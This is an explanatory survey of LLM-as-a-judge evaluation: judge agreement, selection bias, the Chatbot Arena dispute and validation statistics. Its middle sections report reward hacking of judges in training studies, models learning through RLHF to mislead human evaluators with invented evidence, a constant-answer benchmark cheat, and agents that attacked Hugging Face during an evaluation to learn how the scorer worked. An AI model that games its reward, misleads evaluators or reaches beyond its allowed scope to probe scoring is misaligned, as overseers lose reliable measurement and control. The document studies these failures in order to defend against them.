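Han and Kim tested objectivity in the second sense, agreement between judges, on 4,000 comparisons that Chatbot Arena's users had voted on in 2025. Five LLM judges read the same answers in both orders, and Han and Kim ranked the nine evaluated systems by each judge's verdicts and by the votes. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

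Nine systems form 36 pairs. A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs.

| Judge | τ with the users' ranking | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

A researcher who used only Luna would have published a ranking almost unrelated to the users', possibly because Luna ran with its reasoning switched off. More surprisingly, the rankings from the two cheap judges at the top were closer to the users' than those from Opus and Sonnet. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. If so, Opus and Sonnet could be better judges of correctness despite their lower τ.

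Other experiments found smaller differences between judges. Ayyagari's judges agreed closely on AlpacaEval (τ between 0.87 and 0.96) but less well on Arena-Hard (0.42 to 0.87), where a length limit had cut off some answers and judges may have treated these differently. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge left the main ranking of 11 models much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But a keyword-matching program had scored some of the answers, so changing the judge could not affect those scores. The correlation was 0.66 for the share of answerable questions that models got right, which did depend on the judge.

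Changing the judge model, like repeating a run, can change many verdicts while leaving the total score similar. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall score moved by 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, about twice as many as when it reran GPT-4.1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different judges agreed 76% of the time, less often than a single judge agreed with itself. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that six leading models often disagreed about the same safety material, and that how much they disagreed depended on the criterion.

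A newer judge isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) followed two series of models through successive upgrades. Only the upgrade from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion robustly improved on the previous judge.

Consistent scores from an automated judge are not necessarily correct. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical scores across three runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.03 for Llama, compared with 0.51 for Qwen.

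### What automation makes possible

An automated judge lets researchers repeat an old evaluation on a new system. If they have kept the requests, the baseline's answers and the judge, they need only the new system's answers. They can't keep a group of human evaluators in this way, and Jones and Bergen's results show how much a different group can change a win rate. If the old judge is no longer available, researchers can run its replacement on every stored answer. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 requests, so judging 28 systems in both orders requires 42,000 verdicts, which would cost between about $110 and $375 at the prices given by Han and Kim and by Ayyagari. One human verdict per comparison would cost $21,000 at $1 each.

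Researchers can also publish an automated judge for others to inspect. Gao and colleagues released their discriminator, which allowed Deriu and colleagues to find its weaknesses. Researchers who use a commercial model can't publish it, but they can release the prompt and verdicts, as Han and Kim did, so that others can check the calculations.

Automated judges can assess conversations that annotators shouldn't or aren't allowed to read, such as the private emails in Kannan and Vinyals's experiment and the mental-health sessions used by Zhu and colleagues. But using a hosted judge means sending the text to the company that runs it. Han and Kim sent thousands of users' conversations to three such companies, and the dataset's documentation doesn't mention removing personal information. Researchers can avoid sharing the text with a company by running an openly available judge on their own computers.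 They still need people to read some conversations to check the judge, but volunteers can donate conversations for this.

### One choice applied everywhere

An automated evaluation still depends on human judgement. Someone chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides whether accuracy matters more than helpfulness, and those choices apply to every verdict. Human annotators also follow someone's instructions, but they interpret them differently, and some of their individual biases cancel out.

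Suppose each annotator's personal taste shifts system A's win rate by an amount that averages zero across annotators, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 25 annotators share the work equally, the average shift has a standard deviation of 2 points (10/√25). A single LLM judge with a 10-point bias in A's favour will still have that bias after a million comparisons. Averaging over many people does not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

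Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems for which users had a clear preference and measured how many verdicts were needed to identify the preferred system at least 95% of the time. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite met this standard for 22 pairs, while 25 user votes met it for only 15. A verdict from a well-chosen judge was therefore less noisy than a user's vote. But Luna failed on 16 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. With enough votes, users met the standard for every pair, partly because the same votes defined the right answer.

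A second judge helps expose a bad one, but it can't reveal an error that both make. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and only half of these matched the users' preference. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku also reached, seven of the remaining eight matched, but the other 15 pairs were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite each contradicted the users on only one pair, which was the same for both.

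All five judges also scored systems from Mistral and Alibaba between 3 and 19 percentage points lower than the users did. Han and Kim don't claim that the users were right, but if the judges were wrong, every leaderboard that used one of them could repeat the error.

An advantage of a fixed judge is that researchers can change one choice at a time and measure the effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends selecting a few reasonable alternatives in advance and reporting the results for each. Across its eight versions of the instructions, the average score stayed between 49.4 and 53.9, but only 26% of requests had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

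## How evaluated systems come to exploit the judge

The experiments on cost and repeatability kept the evaluated systems fixed and varied the judge. In practice, developers change their systems in response to the scores. A judge that was accurate when checked can become inaccurate after developers have spent months raising the scores it gives their systems.

*Exploiting the judge* means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat when developers choose among versions of a system by the judge's score or train a system on that score. A system that uses tools can also act on the evaluation itself, for example by investigating how the scoring program works.

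### Choosing the version with the best score

Suppose a developer has ten versions of an assistant that differ slightly in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point on a 100-point scale. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and average zero, so the judge doesn't overrate the versions as a group. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. If everything follows a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.4 points. But the version with that score is only about 0.7 points better than average, and the other 2.7 points are the judge's error.

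A version can reach the top by being good or by being overrated. Here the judge's errors are larger than the real differences, so overrating accounts for most of the lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. In the example h² is 1/5, so the overstatement is 0.8 × 3.4, or about 2.7 points. With fifty versions κ is 2.25, and the overstatement grows to 4 points while the real gain reaches only 1.

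Developers who keep every change that seems to help will also keep some harmful ones. If a change makes the assistant 1 point worse and the measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the judge overrates it by 1.5 points on average, so it appears to improve the assistant by half a point.

Some of the error comes from which requests the test happens to contain, and this also affects benchmarks without a judge. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this error on 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, picked the top system in each sample and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled down the average excess because a full set is less noisy than a sample. The resulting correction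 to the top system's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point drop.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winners again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winning score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

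Neither remedy corrects for the judge's own preferences, such as a liking for long answers. Xu and colleagues' correction treats a system's average score over all possible tasks as its true ability, so the effect of such a preference on the score counts as part of that ability.

Optimizing for a judge's score can produce a system that scores well without giving useful answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe a program that returned the same uninformative text to every request. It reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified system had 57.5%, and they had built it without seeing the benchmark's requests. Arena-Hard, another benchmark they exploited, has since changed its judge and enlarged its set of requests, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench still rely on GPT-4 models. Replacing a judge may remove the weakness, but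 it doesn't prove that the new judge lacks it.

### Choosing among answers to one request

Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers to a request before the user sees one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 in this role on 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests with four answers each. GPT-5's choices captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider adequate.

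The judge's scores and the reference scores both varied mostly between requests. Some requests got poor answers from every system, and both sets of scores reflected this. That raised the overall correlation but didn't help anyone choose between four answers to one request. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of its comparisons were ties.

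When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the captured share rose from 21% to 61%. Both captured shares are somewhat inflated because some pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer. Still, much of the missing information was evidently available to the judge but lost in its coarse scores.

### Training on the judge's score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and each training step makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Deriu and colleagues trained a chatbot this way, with a discriminator as the judge, and it ended up giving the same garbled reply to every message. The experiment showed that training can lead a model to exploit a judge's flaws, but not which flaw the model will exploit when the judge has several.

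In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted this before training began. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it, and this verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker recorded whether each answer was right but did not affect training.

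Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns of this sort from earlier work. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × false-positive rate

The *false-positive rate* is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems.

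| | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1.2% | 63% | 1.9 |
| Pattern B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

Pattern B fools the judge at a higher rate, but pattern A earns almost three times as many rewards in total, so training should exploit A first.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fitted any of the patterns, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns, first by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 examples. These were mostly the model's own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the model so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

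The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that showed the pattern, were wrong and still satisfied the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would predict exploitation of one pattern and one of exposure's two factors would predict exploitation of the other.

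| Prediction based on | First exploited pattern named, main runs | First exploited pattern named, two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| How often the model produces it | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern exploited had the highest product of false-positive rate and exposure, but not the highest value of either. The false-positive rate alone was much better at predicting which patterns training would exploit at some point than which it would exploit first. In the runs with the four core judges, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

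Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A pattern was typically rewarded a few hundred times before exploitation started, so higher exposure meant an earlier start. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. By this rule, exploitation would start around step 145 for pattern A and around step 400 for pattern B, which is after the end of the run. In the two-pattern runs, it started about a third earlier than the rule predicts, but still within the range Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

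A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor indicator of how well it resisted exploitation. A judge with extra training in checking mathematics answers scored 97.9% on the evaluated model's normal output, compared with 93.3% for the judge's base model. On hard problems, the evaluated model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the meaningless patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the other judge.

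### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran much of the experiment separately on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. All 12 cases of exploitation came from the hard problems. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so their acceptance rate cannot explain the difference.

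The training method compares each answer with the others to the same problem. It subtracts the average reward of the group of eight and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer gets an *advantage* of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An answer's advantage determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.5, but if it accepts six, each gets only 0.5. On a hard problem, a meaningless answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only accepted one, so it receives a large advantage. Early in training, accepted answers to hard problems had about 2.6 times the advantage of accepted answers to easy ones.

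Training makes a pattern more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer to the same problem. The judge accepts pattern A 63% of the time. On a hard problem where it accepts only 20% of all answers, pattern A does far better than average, so it spreads. On an easy problem where it accepts 64% of answers, pattern A does no better than an honest attempt. The penalties when it is rejected cancel out the rewards when it is accepted, and it doesn't spread.

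Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources.

Exposure predicts only which pattern rises first. In six runs, a second pattern rose later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its outputs are compared mainly with each other, and only something the judge accepts even more often can beat the group's average. The false-positive rate therefore matters more as training continues.

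The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics answers, with patterns that the researchers planted. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of that model. In the three control runs without planted patterns, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would have discovered these flaws in ordinary training. A larger model might find others that nobody listed.

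Judges of conversation usually have subtler weaknesses, such as favoring long or confident answers. Every assistant already writes some answers like these, so its answers presumably trigger these weaknesses often from the start. Nobody needs to plant such weaknesses, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test any of them.

### Systems that act on the evaluation

A system that can run programs and open files can cheat without giving the judge a misleading answer. It could look for the scoring code, tamper with the transcript the judge reads, or change the recorded result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. A more accurate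 judge wouldn't prevent such attacks, so developers have to keep the system away from the scoring program and its records.

### Training that misleads people

Human judges can be exploited too, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people often didn't notice when a system had learned to fool an automated judge. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train assistants in which the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's ratings.

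Wen and colleagues applied the method to two small language models of the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward model had learned from either Chatbot Arena votes or people's ratings of similar arguments. The other wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that people make. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to assess an answer or ten minutes to assess a program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

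| | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved of them more often. Arguments for wrong answers, which had tended to be inconsistent or to cite irrelevant evidence, became coherent and cited invented evidence that looked authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

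The evaluators were no less careful the second time. They used the full three minutes for both sets of answers and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the flawed reward rather than in reinforcement learning in general.

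The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, and the models were weak by current standards. But many ratings of assistants come from people who spend a minute or less on each answer. Training also used either a reward model or a pair of simple tests, never the evaluators' own verdicts. The models learned to exploit these substitutes, and the effect carried over to people because the substitutes shared some of the evaluators' weaknesses. A developer who reads a few transcripts to check for exploitation may be misled in the same way.

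### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with human judges. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let companies test many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and make only the best one public. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then published a model that ranked second. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard.

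To measure the advantage, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations of private testing are less useful, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

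Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and noted that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

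Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible as the effect of luck alone. Against evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points. By the same arithmetic as for the ten assistants, the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. The overlapping margins are a weaker reply, because Singh and colleagues were arguing that a company could publish the higher of two scores from identical models. The 17-point difference was well within the noise, but it was enough to move a model past four competitors.

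The larger disagreement is about model versions that really differ. If voters prefer one of them, fresh votes won't remove its lead. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues regard such testing as fitting models to the leaderboard. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed requests, so the result isn't direct evidence about votes on its website. Whether fitting voters' preferences counts as exploitation depends on how well their votes reflect what users need, which neither side measured.

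Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw them. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. This corrects scores inflated by luck, but not those raised by catering to voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a public limit on the number of versions and publication of every score.

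### Patching a known flaw

Lyu and colleagues tried to block flaws in the judge by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright, but training exploited another pattern in all four. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which made no difference because training had been exploiting a different one. In the other two they blocked the pattern that training had exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

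Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. It failed in the fourth because the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more often than the model's average answer, so training reinforced it only weakly.

Patching works better when it covers every flaw the system is likely to find. One judge, built to verify answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run exploited it. A much larger general-purpose judge from 2026 rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one meaningless pattern on 85% of problems, so a judge that resists most patterns can still fail often on one. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining, as in Gao and colleagues' method, are meant to fix flaws that nobody has listed.

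### Using several judges

Lyu and colleagues used one judge at a time, so the argument that panels would resist exploitation during training relies on a calculation from their results. Two of their judges accepted the same pattern on 63% and 13% of problems. If both had to approve an answer, the panel would accept the pattern on at most 13% of problems, however similar the judges' errors were. When the pattern appears in 1.2% of answers, requiring both approvals reduces the exposure from 1.9 to at most 0.4. No pattern in the main runs took off at an exposure below 1.92.

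When a panel of three judges decides by majority vote, two judges with the same flaw can outvote the third. Requiring a unanimous vote prevents this, but the panel then also rejects more correct answers. As with hard problems, this gives any exploit that still gets through a larger advantage over answering correctly.

Averaging the scores of several judges when choosing among versions removes part of their individual errors, but not any preference they share. With the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. If the same held for judgements of whole systems, a panel of ten would cut the overstatement in the example of ten assistants from 2.7 points to about 1.2 and raise the real gain from 0.7 to about 1.

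### Keeping the judge secret

Developers can't tune a system to a judge they have never used, but an undisclosed judge helps only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from those of the judge they did use. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were in effect undisclosed judges, and the training still made them accept many more wrong answers. Hiding only the questions protects even less, as the program with the constant answer showed.

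A secret judge becomes easier to exploit with repeated use. A company that submits 27 versions and receives 27 scores can choose the one the judge overrates most without knowing how the judge works. To prevent this, the organiser would have to limit the number of submissions, or use the judge only once, on a version the company has already chosen. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the judge for errors.

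### Auditing before training

An audit like Lyu and colleagues' takes little compute compared with a failed training run. They sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model on each set of problems, about 5% of the number in a full run, and tested each pattern on 471 problems with the judge. Models came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 13 hard-problem runs in which some pattern's exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight in which every pattern's exposure was lower. This threshold was partly fitted to those runs, since it is the lowest exposure at which any pattern spread. But when Lyu and colleagues set it using four judges and applied it to three new ones, it correctly predicted the outcome of eight of nine runs.

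The threshold of 1.92 is specific to this model and training method, so a developer with a different set-up would have to find a new one. The ranking of patterns is more likely to carry over, and the developer can use it to decide which flaw to fix first.

A single audit also goes out of date, because a second pattern can take over later in training. Repeating the audit on intermediate versions would probably catch some of these later patterns, although Lyu and colleagues didn't try it. A developer needs an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to find for conversation than for mathematics.

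## How an automated judge is validated

To check whether a judge's verdicts are right, researchers have to compare them with something they trust more. That can be a known fact, a human verdict or an outcome that follows the conversation.

Facts are the best standard for validating an automated judge where they exist, as in a Turing test, in JudgeBench or in the control tests that Li and colleagues gave their discriminators.

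Where there is no such fact, developers mostly compare the judge with people, and the choice of people matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and LLM judges both marked the legal judgments the models drafted, and their marks often diverged. No model passed the written part. With only three candidates and one exam, the study shows that an LLM judge can fail to match experts' marks, but not how often.

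Outcomes, such as whether a customer's problem stayed solved or whether a pupil could do the next exercise alone, are closest to what users want. But they take time to collect, and they depend on more than the conversation.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the judge and a person match. It can be high even if the judge is nearly useless, as in this invented example with 100 replies.

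| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 87 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 2 |

The judge and the person agreed on 89 of 100 replies. But the judge accepted eight of the ten replies that the person rejected, and a program that accepted every reply would have agreed with the person on 90.

*Cohen's kappa* allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own acceptance rate:

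κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person accepts 90% of replies, an automated judge accepts 95%, and they agree on 89%, their agreement is only slightly better than chance. By chance, they would both accept 85.5% of replies and both reject 0.5%, so they would agree on 86%. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.21. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that accepts every reply gets 0.

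Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common bad replies are. If a judge accepts 90% of good replies (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its *specificity*, or 100% minus the false-positive rate), its kappa is 0.70 when half of the replies are good. When 90% of the replies are good, its kappa falls to 0.53, even though its raw agreement rises from 85% to 89%. A reader who knows the sensitivity and specificity can calculate kappa and raw agreement for any mix of replies.

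### Right verdicts, wrong ranking

Developers often care less about single verdicts than about which system is best, so they also measure the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of systems and the correct ordering. A judge can do well on individual verdicts and still rank the systems badly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking can even be exactly reversed.

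A hypothetical judge can answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and it marks a system's answer right if it matches the judge's own. Three systems better than the judge answer those 80 correctly and some of the other 20.

| System | Right answers | Judge's score | Judge's verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 96 | 80% |
| B | 88 | 92 | 80% |
| C | 92 | 88 | 80% |

On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, it accepts only wrong answers. System C makes the fewest mistakes on those questions, so it loses the most points.

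Dorner and colleagues demonstrated this by having GPT-4, which answered 84% of the MMLU knowledge test correctly, mark Claude Sonnet and a series of artificially improved copies of it. That example was deliberately extreme, but the ranking was also badly scrambled when Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, marked the ten leading models of July 2024.

A judge that is often wrong can still rank systems correctly if its errors don't depend on which system it is judging, because such errors only shrink the gaps between scores. If a judge reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, systems whose replies are good 60%, 70% and 80% of the time score about 52%, 54% and 56%.

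Raw agreement with human judges is a weak guarantee that an automated judge ranks systems correctly. If a judge is right about 85% of each system's replies, its errors could raise one system's score by 15 points and lower another's by 15, which would hide a real gap of 30 points. To guarantee the order of two systems that are two points apart, agreement would have to be about 99%. Real errors are rarely so one-sided, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether they are.

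### Comparing the judge with individual annotators

A kappa of 0.5 may be poor, or it may be as good as any person could achieve on the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore test whether an LLM would be an acceptable substitute for one of the people. At least three annotators label the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them. The test then has five steps:

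1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, measure how closely the LLM matches the remaining annotators, and how closely the person set aside matches them.
3. Count the share of items on which the LLM is at least as close as that person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is reliably higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
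5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a stricter statistical threshold because there are several tests. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For example, the person might be at least as close on 85 of 100 items and the LLM on 78. The seven-point gap is smaller than a 15-point allowance, but 100 items are too few to show this reliably, so the LLM fails against this person. With 400 items and the same proportions, the LLM would pass. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the LLM is a worse annotator.

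The allowance reflects how much cheaper an LLM is than the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for untrained online workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the allowance and the reason for choosing it.

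Six models from 2024 were tested on ten collections of human labels. With plain instructions, none passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the majority of the experts 68% of the time, about as often as two experts matched each other (66%). Each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons.

The result can also vary within a task. When four experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity, but they all failed on the same four of the ten qualities, which tended to require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An overall pass or fail would have hidden this difference.

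A judge can do better on the test, as on raw agreement, by giving the most common label. In one collection of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for factual consistency. A small Mistral model gave the top score about as often and passed the test for this quality, while the stronger models gave it only about 30% of the time and failed. Yet across all qualities, the Mistral model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

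Their test requires the same people to label many items, which often isn't possible. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing panels. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. The LLM passes if disagreement reliably grows by less than 10%.

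With step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, covering text, images, sound and video. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the number to 95, though some of that increase is probably luck. Results depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed when assessing the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when assessing hate speech or persuasion. On the one dataset with independently known labels, a collection of photographs, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

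### When people disagree

The panel test can pass an LLM that answers at random if people barely agree with each other. With an LLM on the panel, the test allows agreement to fall by a tenth of the people's disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6, so agreement may fall by 0.06, to 0.34. A random LLM would fail because it would lower agreement to about 0.13, since only one of the panel's three pairs would still consist of two people. But if people's agreement is only 0.05, it may fall by 0.095, and a random LLM would lower it by only about 0.03, so the LLM can pass.

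Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random judges began to pass the test when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets in which people chose between generated outputs.

The next step depends on why people disagree. If the instructions were unclear or the annotators careless, the researchers should fix the problem and collect the labels again. But if people want different things from a conversation, a majority label hides real differences of opinion. Calderon and colleagues give the example of offensive language, where an annotator from an affected group may be the only one to recognise it.

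A judge can pass the test while ignoring a minority whose opinions differ. When Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different opinions, judges that followed the larger group usually passed. They propose running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from each group. If researchers don't know who belongs to which group, they can also fail a judge that makes a panel agree much more than an all-human panel does, since the judge may be ignoring differences between people.

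### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can adjust its results. Epidemiologists have long used such a correction for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The replies that a judge accepts are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

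Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts 55% of a system's replies, the corrected acceptance rate is 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. This correction is right as long as the judge's error rates apply to that system.

Now suppose a second system is equally good, but its bad replies are more fluent and the judge's specificity falls to 0.6.

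| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good replies | 50% | 50% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 55% | 65% |
| Corrected with the first system's error rates | 50% | 64% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The uncorrected scores put the second system 10 points ahead, and the borrowed correction increases this false lead to 14 because it divides by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.7 here. A worse judge has a smaller J, so the formula magnifies any mismatch more.

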